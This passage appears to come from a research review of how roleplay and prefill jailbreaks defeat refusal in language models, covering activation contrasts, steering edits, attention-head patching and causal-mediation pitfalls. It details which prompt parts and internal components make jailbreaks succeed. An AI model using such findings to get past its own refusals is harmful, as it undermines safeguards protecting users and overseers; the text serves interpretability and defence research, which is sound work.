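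Chowdhury and colleagues also report averages that include a fourth model, Qwen 3. Without a persona, adding the scenario raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points when the suffix was present, but by only about 3.4 points when it was absent. The difference, 35.0 points, is the interaction between scenario and suffix. Adding the suffix to the scenario raised compliance by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4. With a persona, the interaction was −9.2 points, so the scenario added slightly less when the suffix was present.

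The interaction without a persona may partly reflect how close each prompt already was to getting an answer. Log-odds correct for this. By a rough calculation from the three-model table, the scenario raises the log-odds of harmful compliance by 0.39 when added to the plain request and by 1.68 when added to the suffix. The scenario and suffix therefore seem to reinforce each other, though averages over such varied conditions can't confirm this.

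The exact effect sizes depend on a language model's judgement of the replies. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 labels as uncertain, and most of those were labels of harmful compliance. If every uncertain label and every reply classed as "other" were relabelled in whichever way changed the result most, the 38.4-point effect could range from 9.9 to 57.2 points. The persona's 12.4-point increase could become a decrease, and both interactions could change sign. Errors this one-sided are unlikely, but the effects of adding the scenario to the suffix, or the suffix to the scenario, are clearly better supported than the rest.

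In the original comparison, the plain and roleplay prompts also differed in their system messages. Chowdhury and colleagues removed that difference in this experiment by keeping the system message policy the same for all eight versions, and the full roleplay still cut Llama's refusals on AdvBench from 94.9% to 2.9%. Removing a system message is therefore not needed to explain the reversal.

The scoring also changed between the two comparisons. Gemma refused 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests in the original comparison but 98.8% in the new one, although it had no system message in the original. The new comparison used about half of the requests, but that could explain the gap only if Gemma had answered almost all of the others. The gap more likely arose because the original comparison labeled replies using a list of phrases, while the new one used a language model that read them.

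### An internal pattern that several roleplays share

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for internal changes common to their roleplays. Let r be the contrast between harmful and harmless requests (the difference between their average activations) in plain prompts, and d the same contrast in roleplay prompts. The share of the original contrast that survives the roleplay is

retained contrast = (d · r) / (r · r)

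If r = (4, 0) and d = (1, 1), the result is 4/16, or 0.25. The contrast has shortened and turned away from its original direction.

In the late layers of three models, AdvBench requests that got past refusal with the roleplay retained 0.75 to 0.80 of the contrast over the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens that introduce the reply. Requests that the models still refused retained 0.26 to 0.30 over those template tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". They found it in all four roleplays, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and in roleplays written by an automated method. In the automated roleplays, successful attacks retained 0.88 to 0.94 over the request and 0.05 to 0.09 just before the reply, averaged over all layers.

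Part of the pattern is expected, since a suffix placed after the request can't alter the request's activations. But the position of the text doesn't explain everything, because the persona and the beginning of the scenario come before the request and could alter the activations both over the request and before the reply. The system message also differed in this measurement for the Llama and Qwen models. Gemma, which had no system message, showed much the same pattern, with 0.80 over the request and 0.11 before the reply.

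The pattern carries over to another roleplay better than its exact values do. With Llama on AdvBench, requests that got past refusal in the historical roleplay retained 0.26 of the contrast before the reply, while those the model still refused in the military roleplay retained only 0.15. The military figure comes from just five requests, but it suggests that a cut-off chosen on one roleplay could fail on another, as the probes may have.

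### Steering with and without a persona

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested whether these activations affect the reply by adding back the contrast that each roleplay had removed. In Llama, adding it at the same layer and strength restored refusal on every AdvBench request in all four roleplays. In Qwen 3, where they tried only one strength, adding it at the best layer raised refusals by 99.2 points in a roleplay about a red-team exercise but by only 0.2 points in the military one. They computed and tested the contrasts on the same requests, so the numbers are exploratory.

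A more careful experiment used separate requests to choose and test the edits. For each part of the prompt, they computed

v = average activation without the part − average activation with it

and added this vector, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the template tokens before the reply. Subtracting the scenario's average effect in this way should make the model behave more as if the scenario were absent. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, on 258 AdvBench requests in the military and red-team roleplays:

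| Effect removed | Other parts in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Suffix | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Scenario | Suffix and persona | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Suffix | Scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Suffix | Scenario and persona | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona | Scenario and suffix | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

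Removing either effect lowered harmful compliance in all four models when the prompt had no persona. Adding a persona usually made the edits much weaker, although Gemma's scenario edit kept nearly all of its effect. Some weakening is expected because the scenario itself adds less when a persona is present. In the three-model results above, it added 39.4 points to the suffix alone and 29.3 points to the suffix and persona. Llama's steering effect fell much more, by about three quarters.

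The results also differed widely between the two roleplays, which the averages don't show. In Gemma, removing the suffix's effect lowered harmful compliance by about 70 points in the red-team roleplay. In the military roleplay, it raised compliance by 11 points at one layer and lowered it by 2 at the other. In Qwen 3, which layer worked better depended on the roleplay. Intervening at layer 17 lowered compliance by 63.6 points in the military roleplay and 23.3 in the red-team one. Intervening at layer 19 raised it by 4.7 points in the military roleplay and lowered it by 57.8 in the red-team one.

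Chowdhury and colleagues computed a new vector for each change to the prompt, so they tested whether a procedure carries over. Ball and colleagues tested whether a single vector does, by taking it from one prompt style and using it unchanged on another. The procedure's failures are perhaps more surprising, since each vector came from the prompt style it had to repair. They may result from keeping one strength per model and editing only a few tokens, whereas Ball and colleagues edited every token.

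Where the edits worked, they often made the models refuse harmless requests too. Removing the scenario's effect without a persona raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama, 87.4 in Gemma, 13.9 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.3 in Qwen 3. For one roleplay and layer in Gemma, the increase reached 98.4 points. In Gemma, at least, the vector seems mainly to represent refusal of any request, harmful or not.

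However, the harmless prompts were a poor baseline. Before the edit, the judge marked 82% of Gemma's replies to the harmless military prompts as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After the edit, Gemma refused almost all of these prompts. The share of useful replies still rose from 9% to over 43%, because the judge also counted refusals as useful if they offered a safe alternative.

### Three attention heads in Llama

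To find which components carry these effects, Chowdhury and colleagues copied the outputs of single modules and heads at the template tokens between two versions of the same prompt. They did this only in Llama, with the red-team roleplay and AdvBench.

Three heads in layer 15 had the largest effect. In prompts with the scenario and suffix but no persona, replacing their outputs with those from a run without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points and raised refusals by 62.8. Putting the heads' outputs from a run with the scenario into a prompt with only the suffix raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points. So the jailbreak often depends on these heads, but their outputs alone are usually not enough to produce it.

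The three heads had a larger effect than the whole attention module of layer 15, which lowered harmful compliance by 37.2 points. Other heads in the layer presumably have the opposite effect. Of three random groups of heads from the same layer, one had almost no effect and one raised harmful compliance by 16.3 points. The third included one of the selected heads and lowered harmful compliance by 37.2 points, which suggests that this head accounts for much of the three heads' effect. Chowdhury and colleagues left this group out of their main plots but report it separately.

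The effect remained large on new requests. It was 81.2 points on the 32 requests used to choose the heads, though that choice probably inflated the figure. It was 55.5 points on 128 other requests and 56.2 on another 258. Earlier analyses in the same project had already used at least 230 of those 258, so that last test was not fully independent. All of these requests used the same roleplay, so the results don't show whether the effect carries over to a different one.

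Replacing the heads' outputs changed refusals of harmless requests by at most 0.4 points, compared with 33.5 for steering. This doesn't show that the heads are more selective, because the replacement outputs came from runs on the same harmless requests, which Llama rarely refuses, while the steering vector came from harmful requests.

### The same component with a persona present

The three heads were not tested together in prompts with a persona, but some whole modules were. The table gives the change in harmful compliance when the experimenters replaced a module's output with the one from a run without the scenario or suffix (removal), and when they made the opposite transfer (insertion):

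| Effect and module | Removal, no persona | Removal, persona | Insertion, no persona | Insertion, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, attention in layer 15 | −37.2 | −8.5 | +10.9 | +24.4 |
| Scenario, feed-forward in layer 13 | −23.3 | −5.4 | +7.0 | +26.7 |
| Suffix, feed-forward in layer 10 | −33.3 | −11.2 | +10.9 | +28.7 |

Removal had a larger effect than insertion when the prompt had no persona. Adding a persona reversed this order for all three modules. The reversal doesn't show that a persona changes what the modules do, because they could be doing exactly the same thing in both cases.

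Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the suffix pushes towards answering by 3, the scenario by 3 and the persona by 2, and that the model answers if the total is above 5.5. One module supplies 2 of the scenario's 3 units, whether or not there is a persona:

| Parts in the prompt | Total before | Edit | Total after | Reply before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario and suffix | 6 | Remove 2 | 4 | Answer, then refusal |
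| All three | 8 | Remove 2 | 6 | Answer both times |
| Suffix | 3 | Insert 2 | 5 | Refusal both times |
| Persona and suffix | 5 | Insert 2 | 7 | Refusal, then answer |

The persona adds enough that the jailbreak can still work after the removal, and it brings a refused prompt close enough to the threshold for the insertion to push it over. This would account for the reversal in the Llama results without any change in the module's contribution. Measuring the logits of refusal and agreement tokens would help test this explanation, since a constant contribution should shift them by similar amounts with and without a persona.

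In jailbreaks generally, a component can have the same role in two prompt styles but a very different effect on attack success, because the styles start at different distances from refusal. A small effect on a strong jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that the component no longer matters.

### What the heads respond to

Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the three heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, because the scenario presents the request as something to carry out within an exercise. They wrote three instructions of each kind and tested them on 32 requests. The model refused every request when the instructions were to carry out the activity, while harmful compliance was between 53.1% and 81.2% when they were to analyse it.

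Copying the heads' outputs from the first kind of prompt into the second lowered harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points, while random heads lowered it by at most 3.1. But copying between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed harmful compliance, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in another. These transfers should have had no effect if the heads tracked only the difference between acting and analysing. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on wording and doesn't isolate that difference.

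The main transfer would be ambiguous even without this problem. The model refused all the prompts the head outputs came from and answered most of the prompts they were transferred to, so the heads may have just carried a signal to refuse. A better test would use acting and analysing instructions that the model refuses equally often.

They also tested whether the suffix acts through a chain from the feed-forward module in layer 10 to three attention heads in layer 12. On 32 requests, replacing the module's output lowered harmful compliance by 40.6 points, replacing the heads' outputs lowered it by 34.4, and replacing both lowered it by 53.1. If the module worked through the heads, restoring the heads' original outputs should have weakened the effect of replacing the module's output, but that effect stayed at 40.6 points. So both components influence the reply, but there was no sign of the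 proposed chain.

### Transfer results compared

The table below also includes two earlier probe studies. "Partly" means that a result held in only some models or roleplays, or that it held but was clearly weaker.

| Study | Source style | Target style | What transferred | How it was scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Personality system prompts | Role prompts shared by users | Probe of attack success: partly | AUROC, 0.976 on the source and 0.890 on the target |
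| Luo and colleagues | Plain requests | Jailbreak wrappers | Probe of harmfulness: mostly, but not as a predictor of success | AUROC, 0.803 for harmfulness and 0.220 for success |
| Kirch and colleagues | Known attack methods | A left-out attack method | Probe of attack success: often not | Accuracy, averaging 41% to 79% |
| Kirch and colleagues | Jailbreak attempts | Plain harmful requests | Steering guided by a probe: yes | Harmful compliance, from 21.0% to 4.8% with the best probe |
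| Ball and colleagues | One class of jailbreak | Several classes, including its own | Steering effect of a vector: yes | Successful attacks that still worked, at most 13.9% in four models |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Four written roleplays | Automated roleplays | Loss of contrast before the reply: yes | Share of the plain contrast retained, 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Scenario and suffix | The same with a persona | Steering recipe for the scenario: partly | Change in harmful compliance, from −54.5 to −14.1 points in Llama |
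| Chowdhury and colleagues | Scenario and suffix | The same with a persona | Influence of attention in layer 15: yes, but not its size | Change in harmful compliance after removal, from −37.2 to −8.5 points |

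## Mistaking what was set for what was measured

When an experimenter lowers a refusal signal and the model then answers a harmful request, the experiment shows how the model responds to that change. It doesn't show that any jailbreak lowers the signal, or how much of a jailbreak's success depends on lowering it, though it is easy to report the result as if it did.

### Seeing a value and setting it

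Let M be an internal signal and Y the event that the model gives harmful help. The probability of Y when M happens to equal m, P(Y | M = m), can differ from its probability when an experimenter sets M to m, P(Y | do(M = m)). Here is an invented case in which the signal has no influence on the reply:

| Wording | Requests | Signal low | Signal high | Harmful help, at either value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
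| Blunt | 100 | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Veiled | 100 | 80 | 20 | 70% |

Of the 100 requests with a low signal, 2 blunt and 56 veiled requests get harmful replies, so P(Y | M = low) is 58%. Of the 100 with a high signal, 8 blunt and 14 veiled requests do, so P(Y | M = high) is 22%. Someone who only recorded the signal would find a gap of 36 points. But setting the signal low on all 200 requests would give 80 harmful replies, or 40%, and so would setting it high. The gap exists only because the wording affects both the signal and the reply.

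Recording a signal can also miss a real influence. If the signal is high on every request in the sample, there are no low values to compare them with, even though setting it low might change every reply.

The indirect effect that Mueller and colleagues define depends on z₂, the value the experimenter substitutes for the mediator. We can therefore learn about a jailbreak from this effect only if the jailbreak itself moves the mediator close to z₂.

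### How much of an attack one signal carries

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model complies with 2% of plain harmful requests and its refusal signal is high on all of them. Forcing the signal low raises compliance to 95%. A jailbreak raises compliance to 60% but lowers the signal on only 10% of requests.

To find how much of the attack works through the signal, give the plain requests the signal values that occur under the attack and leave everything else alone:

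compliance = 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 2% = 11.3%

In general, the part of the effect that passes through M is

Σ P(Y | do(M = m), plain) × [P(M = m | attack) − P(M = m | plain)]

where the sum covers the possible values of M. Here it is 9.3 points. The attack's total effect is 58 points, so the signal carries about 16% of it, even though forcing the signal low makes the model answer almost everything.

This calculation assumes that forcing the signal low has the same effect as the attack's lowering of it, that the edit disturbs nothing else that affects the reply, and that the requests on which the attack lowers the signal respond to a low signal in the same way as the others. Out of 100 plain requests, 5 get no harmful help even when the signal is low, and 2 get it even when the signal is high, so lowering the signal would not change those 7 replies. If the 10 requests on which the attack lowers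 the signal include all 7, only 3 replies change, but if they include none of the 7, all 10 change. Without the last assumption, the averages allow anything from 3 to 10 points.

The calculation also measures the signal's effect in plain requests, which may differ from its effect under the attack. If the model complies with 95% of attacked requests that have a low signal, it must comply with about 56.1% of the others to give 60% overall. If a defender then restores the signal to high in every attacked run, and the repaired requests behave like the rest, compliance falls from 60% to 56.1%, or 3.9 points. This is less than the 9.3 points that the change in the signal would achieve alone, because the rest of the attack already gets an answer to more than half of the requests. The 3.9-point figure is more useful to a defender because it measures how much compliance would fall if the attack no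 longer changed the signal.

Social scientists face the same difficulties when they ask whether a treatment changes behaviour by changing an attitude. If they measure the attitude, something else may have caused both the attitude and the behaviour. If they manipulate it, they may change other attitudes too.

Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, discuss the problem in neuroscience. They argue that words such as "representation" and "encoding" suggest a causal role that recordings cannot establish. For a stimulus s, recorded activity r and behaviour b, they give a formula for the effect of r on b:

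effect = Cov(s, b) / Cov(s, r)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. When the stimulus is either present or absent, the formula divides the change in behaviour by the change in activity. This is correct only if the stimulus affects behaviour solely through that activity. Jones and Kording stress that researchers usually record a tiny proportion of the neurons, so they can't rule out other routes.

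In the invented jailbreak, the formula gives 58/10 = 5.8, so each request with a lowered signal would have to produce 5.8 harmful replies. This is impossible, so the attack must work at least partly in some other way. If the attack had lowered the signal on 70% of requests, the formula would have given 58/70 = 0.83, which looks reasonable but could be just as wrong.

Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make it more believable that some internal activity mediates a behaviour. The activity should correlate with the stimulus and the behaviour, inactivating it should stop the behaviour, activating it should produce the behaviour, and the same activity should not appear in parallel streams. Studies of refusal often provide the first three. The fourth is harder to provide because models can carry the same signal in several places, and it matters most for jailbreaks, which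 may use a route that nobody recorded.

### Readings that could not have come out differently

Directional ablation always sets the projection to zero, so reporting that it "eliminated the model's refusal signal" only describes the edit. Reading the projection a layer later is of limited help, because each layer adds to the residual stream and so the experimenter's change carries forward. If steering adds 3 to the projection and a later reading is 3.4 higher than in the unedited run, the model's own response is only 0.4.

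An attacker can also set a value that a researcher later reads. In Kwon's study of prefilling, the projection on a harm direction at the start of the reply was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it. The projection was lower still when Kwon forced the reply to open by announcing a fun fact (−0.82) or agreeing to write a poem (−0.11). It seems to depend on the words at that position, which the attacker or the experimenter chose, so the drop under attack may not show that the model's recognition of harm was suppressed. Kwon therefore offers the drop only as an illustration.

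Some readings can't change, such as those over the prompt during a prefill attack. Kwon calls their survival "structural, not a measurement". On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the harm probe gave an average score of 0.975 to the harmful prompts that the model answered with the prefill and 0.966 to those that it refused without the prefill. The prefill turned almost all of the refusals into answers, so the two groups contain nearly the same prompts with the same activations. Their similar scores therefore don't show that the attack leaves recognition of harm intact.

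The same applies to using the probe as a monitor. It caught 100% of the prefill attacks with no false alarms, but this only measures how well it tells AdvBench requests from ordinary instructions. It did worse on XSTest, a more informative test which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. There, it gave unsafe prompts an average score of only 0.49 and flagged 12% of the safe ones.

Kwon weakened the prefill until the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29, so that the result of the comparison was not fixed in advance. The probe's score predicted which requests the model refused, with an AUROC of 0.63 at one layer and 0.72 at the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. This is moderate evidence that recognising harm affects whether the model refuses when the attack is weak. Kwon's AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52 under the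 full prefill instead measure how well the model's refusals separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Restoring refusal during a prefill attack

In one of Kwon's interventions against the attack, replacing the activation at the start of the reply with an average taken from harmful prompts made the model refuse 100% of the time. An average from harmless prompts did the same at every layer, so the refusals don't show that the patch restored the model's knowledge that the request was harmful. Kwon concludes that either patch breaks the continuation from the prefilled words, after which the model goes back to refusing. It can still refuse because the harmful request remains in the prompt, where later tokens can attend to it.

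Adding only the harm direction, which had done better than a matched-norm control, is a more specific edit. It worked mainly when Kwon added it early in the reply, and only above a certain strength. Adding it over the first half of the reply, including the prefilled words, brought refusals to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole reply (41%). Adding it over the second half brought them to only 6%, even at double strength. Leaving out the prefilled words reduced the effect to 3% or less, and halving the strength over the whole reply reduced it to zero.

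Kwon also computed the average difference between activations early in a plain refusal and early in a prefilled reply. Adding this difference over the first half of the reply raised refusals of new requests from about 0% to 74%. Adding a random vector of the same length produced 0% refusals. Refusals of prefilled harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The result was similar in a second small model, at 69% compared with 2%.

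This is a much better result than the 100% patch because it depends on the direction of the edit and has little effect on harmless requests. But the activations from the plain runs came from tokens at which the model was already writing a refusal, so the vector may encode the wording of a refusal as well as any decision to refuse. Adding the vector is enough to restore refusal, but this doesn't show that the prefill works because those activations are missing.

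In a third experiment on that question, Kwon prevented early reply tokens from attending to the prefilled words, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon instead removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt as a control, refusals stayed at about 1%. One interpretation is that the prefilled words suppress a safety mechanism, which starts working again once their influence is gone.

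Kwon tested this on the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. Cutting the same attention reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The results were similar in a base model with 7 billion parameters. Since a model with no refusals to suppress responds in much the same way, most of the effect must come from language models' ordinary tendency to continue what they have started. Kwon also found a small effect specific to safety training. When cutting the attention made harmful continuations less likely, more of the freed probability went to refusal words in the safety-trained model than in the base model (0.24 compared with 0.03 on Kwon's measure).

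Without the base model for comparison, the rise in refusals would have looked like the return of a suppressed mechanism. Kwon measured the rise, but the phrase "restored refusal" also described a cause that had not been measured. Kwon, an independent researcher, ran the full set of experiments on only two small models, and the rise did not clearly appear in the 7-billion-parameter chat model. Larger models could behave differently.

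### Steering vectors far larger than natural changes

An edit can also change behaviour by taking activations far outside their usual range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether effective steering recreates the activation a model normally has when it performs a task. A Llama model translated English words into Spanish and a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, so neither task involved refusal.

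Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a question. The correct version paired each example with its own answer, and the shuffled version mixed the answers up. The steering vector combined the average outputs of one or more attention heads over 45 correct prompts. Shih and colleagues added it to the final token of shuffled prompts and measured how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. They divided this increase by the gain from copying in the correct run's final-token activations at the chosen layer and every later layer. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much as the copying gave.

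| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct run | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steer at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steer at the usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steer with four other directions of the same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations in the correct and shuffled runs. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The effective steering vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, which are 77 and 26 times as long. The vectors had no effect when scaled to the length of the natural change, and neither did the model's own activation from the correct run. So effective steering did not work by recreating that activation.

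The last row of the table is a matched-norm control. In Llama, only the right vector worked, so its direction clearly mattered. In Qwen, three of the four other directions worked at least as well as the right one. The Llama vector passed this control but failed the test at its natural size, so a matched-norm control can't replace that test.

The ratios of 77 and 26 probably exaggerate how unusual the steering vectors are for these models. The vectors came from attention heads in later layers than those where Shih and colleagues added them. At the earlier layers, the final token may not yet carry much information about the task, so the natural change there would be small. This could also explain why copying one activation failed, since later layers could still use the shuffled examples. The refusal vectors in Wen and colleagues' prompt injection study likewise had little effect in early layers.

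Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there. By "unnatural" they mean only that the edit was much larger than the natural change at that layer. They don't rule out that the model represents the task elsewhere, or across several activations.

They also give an example of an edit that does change what a model uses in its computation. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. Editing the activation at the token that recorded this bit let them flip its internal value without changing the written one. Reading the flipped value back would not have shown that the model used it, so they looked at what the model did next.

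A Qwen model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards a particular answer.

Judged by output, ordinary steering did almost as well as the successful state edit, producing the intended next state on 64.3% of new examples in the first version. But only 5.7% to 13.4% of the steering edit's squared length lay in the part of the activation that the state edit had used. Two edits can therefore produce similar answers while changing mostly different parts of the activation.

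There is no known rule for what should happen next in refusal, so an equally strict test isn't available. The nearest equivalent is a second task in which the same internal change should have a different effect on the output. In Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task, for example, a request that seems more harmful should make the model agree instead of refuse.

### Directions that matter only when someone sets them

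A patch can mislead even when its values come from real runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* defined a case in which copying along one direction changes the output although the model doesn't normally use that direction. The direction combines two others:

v = (v disconnected + v dormant) / √2

Neither direction explains why the two prompts get different replies. The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the model, and the dormant direction can change the output but has the same value in both prompts.

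Suppose the first number in an activation is the disconnected part and the second is the dormant part. A refused run has h_P = (2, 0), a jailbroken run has h_J = (−2, 0), and later layers read only the second number. The projections on v are √2 and −√2, so the patch is

h′ = h_J + 2√2 v = (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The second number is now 2, although it was 0 in both runs. If a value of 2 there triggers refusal, v appears to carry the refusal signal. But copying the whole activation would give (2, 0), and the jailbreak would still work. The patch changed the reply through the dormant second number, by an amount that came from the difference in the disconnected first number.

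*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports an example in GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. An optimised search found a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. The same effect may explain Hase and colleagues' finding that editing a fact can work in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it. The edit may activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

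Such results could also mean that the layer contains two signals that the model actually uses and that normally cancel out, so that changing only one reveals its effect. The paper describes this as possible but unlikely to be true of as many layers as would be needed.

The risk is greatest when an experimenter searches for the direction with the largest effect, because the search can find such combinations. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions this way, but they worked in the residual stream, where the paper describes the problem as less likely, and their main tests removed a direction instead of copying a value along it. LOCA also carries some of this risk, since it favours directions that have a large effect on the output and differ greatly between the runs. But it chooses among features that an autoencoder has already learned, so it can't freely construct a misleading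 combination. In either case, the experimenter can check the result by copying the whole activation. If copying the value along the direction restores refusal but copying the whole activation doesn't, the experimenter needs to explain why.

Moving along a straight line between two natural activations can also produce an unnatural one. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop in weekday order. Steering in a straight line from one day to another cut across the loop, and the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Steering along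 the loop moved the probability through the days in between.

These tasks had a known order, and refusal may have a simpler shape. But the result shows that an edit can be unnatural for reasons other than its length.

### Control without naturalness

An edit that stops jailbreaks and leaves harmless requests alone is a valuable defence even if the activations it produces never occur in the unedited model. Jones and Kording make a similar point about neuroscience. Engineers who use brain activity to control a prosthetic device don't need to know what causes what, and research that mapped how neurons respond to stimuli helped to produce such devices and new treatments. Jones and Kording add that this success is not a reason to stop asking what the findings mean.

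Kwon's patch from harmless prompts made the model refuse every prefilled harmful request, though this doesn't show anything specific about how the model represents harm. The patch could still be a good defence against prefilling if it also left replies to harmless requests intact. Testing it as a defence would require measuring harmful help, coherence and refusals of harmless requests, measurements that an explanation of prefilling would not need.

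A direction's usefulness can also depend on details that have little to do with what it represents. When Kwon added the harm direction only to the prefilled model's reply, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones. Adding it to the prompt as well, at the same strength, raised these figures to 58% and 40%, probably because this also made harmless prompts look harmful. When Kwon added the direction only to the reply but increased the strength to 1.5, the model refused 74% of harmful requests and 28% of harmless ones. At a strength of 2, it stopped producing coherent text.

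The argument for control does not support claims about jailbreaks in general. If an edit works through a mechanism that no attack uses, its success on one attack gives little reason to expect success on others, so it has to be tested on them too. There is some reason to expect an edit that reverses a change common to many attacks to work on new ones, though Chowdhury and colleagues' mixed steering results show that this isn't guaranteed.

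### Natural sizes and better controls

An experimenter who wants to explain a jailbreak should first measure what the jailbreak does to the signal, then set the signal to those values. The most direct way is to copy each request's own value from its jailbroken run into its plain run:

h′ = h_P + ((h_J − h_P) · v) v

This is LOCA's patch in reverse. In the invented case with the 58-point attack, it would give each request its own value, which would remove the uncertainty about which requests have a low signal. It would still need the check against misleading directions, and it would measure only what the signal does by itself in a plain prompt.

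For steering, a simple figure to report is

relative size = length of the edit / median length of the natural change

where the natural change is the difference between the plain and jailbroken activations at the same layer and position. For Shih and colleagues' vectors, with correct and shuffled prompts in place of plain and jailbroken ones, it is 77 and 26. Testing an edit at a relative size of 1 and at several larger sizes would show whether it needs unusual activations to work. A failure at 1 doesn't prove that the model ignores the signal, since the jailbreak may make small changes at many layers and tokens that only matter together.

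A matched-norm control then tests whether the direction matters, but a random direction may be too weak a comparison. In Shih and colleagues' experiment on Qwen, the random direction scored only 0.175, while three directions taken from related activations scored over 0.6. Researchers who used only the random direction would have concluded that the steering vector was specific to its task.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control. They copied activations between low-confidence and high-confidence answers, in both directions, and also between answers with the same level of confidence. Any copied activation brings in unrelated content from another question, so the same-level swaps show how much disturbance this causes. The model's stated confidence changed more, and in the expected direction, when the levels differed. The equivalent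 for a jailbreak would be to copy activations into a successful attack, either from another successful attack or from a refusal, and compare the effects.

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether their edits moved activations further than two ordinary runs differ from each other, and found that they did not. Few studies of refusal report this check. It is useful but not conclusive, because an average of activations could pass even if no ordinary run produces it. The centre of a circle, for example, is closer to every point on the circle than many of those points are to each other. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the average of high-confidence and low-confidence activations doesn't represent medium confidence.

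### New requests

A vector tested on the same requests it was computed from may work partly because it contains those requests. If the vector is the average difference over 10 requests, each request's difference makes up a tenth of it. With 200 requests the share is 0.5%, so this problem is small in large samples.

Choosing the layer and strength that score best can also make an edit look more effective than it is. Suppose an edit restores refusal 10% of the time at each of 28 layers, and an experimenter tests every layer on 50 requests. If the random errors are independent across layers, the highest-scoring layer will show a rate of about 19% on average, although it is no better than the others. Testing that layer again on new requests would bring the estimate back to about 10%.

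Kwon searched over layers and strengths, then fixed two settings and tested them on 100 requests that overlapped with the earlier ones. At one of these settings, the harm direction restored refusals in 48% of cases and the random control in 14%. Kwon then recomputed the direction from 200 other requests and tested it on 100 new ones. The rates were then 42% and 13%. The advantage over the control fell only from 34 to 29 percentage points, so overlap between requests explains little of the original effect. But both sets came from AdvBench, so the result is weak evidence about requests written in a different style.

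Shih and colleagues went further in separating their data. They used 45 prompts to compute each vector and 32 to choose the layer and strength, then made the comparison with the natural change on 64 prompts they had not used before.

### Declaring the set of interventions

A result such as "patching restores 60% of refusals" is an average over requests and interventions, and it can change if either set changes. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes stating both sets in advance. If D is the distribution of inputs, Π the distribution of interventions, and Y a score between 0 and 1, the quantity to estimate is

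θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

In a jailbreak experiment, D might be all successful roleplay attacks on HarmBench requests, and Π might be a patch at one randomly chosen layer. A claim about the best layer would need a different Π.

Asiaee's experiments used GPT-2 small and a network that recognises handwritten digits. They didn't involve jailbreaks, but they show how much the choice of intervention matters. One test compared the digit network with a compressed version while swapping some of the internal values between two images. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The claim that the compressed network behaves like the original is therefore incomplete without a description of the swaps.

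With n independent tests, the true value lies within the following distance of the measured average, with probability at least 1 − δ:

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 100 tests and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 13.6 points. It is valid only if the experimenter fixed the number of tests in advance and estimated one quantity. Asiaee gives wider margins for other ways of working, and for 100 tests per estimate they come to:

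| What the experimenter did | Margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Fixed one test in advance | ±13.6 |
| Tested 28 layers and reported the best | ±18.7 |
| Checked the result after every request and could stop at any time | ±25.9 |

The second margin divides δ by 28, and the third replaces it with 6δ/(π²n²), so that the chances of error over all possible stopping points add up to at most δ. These simple margins are conservative. Asiaee also uses a method that accounts for the observed variation, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. The saving would probably be smaller for yes-or-no scores near 50%, where the variation is greatest.

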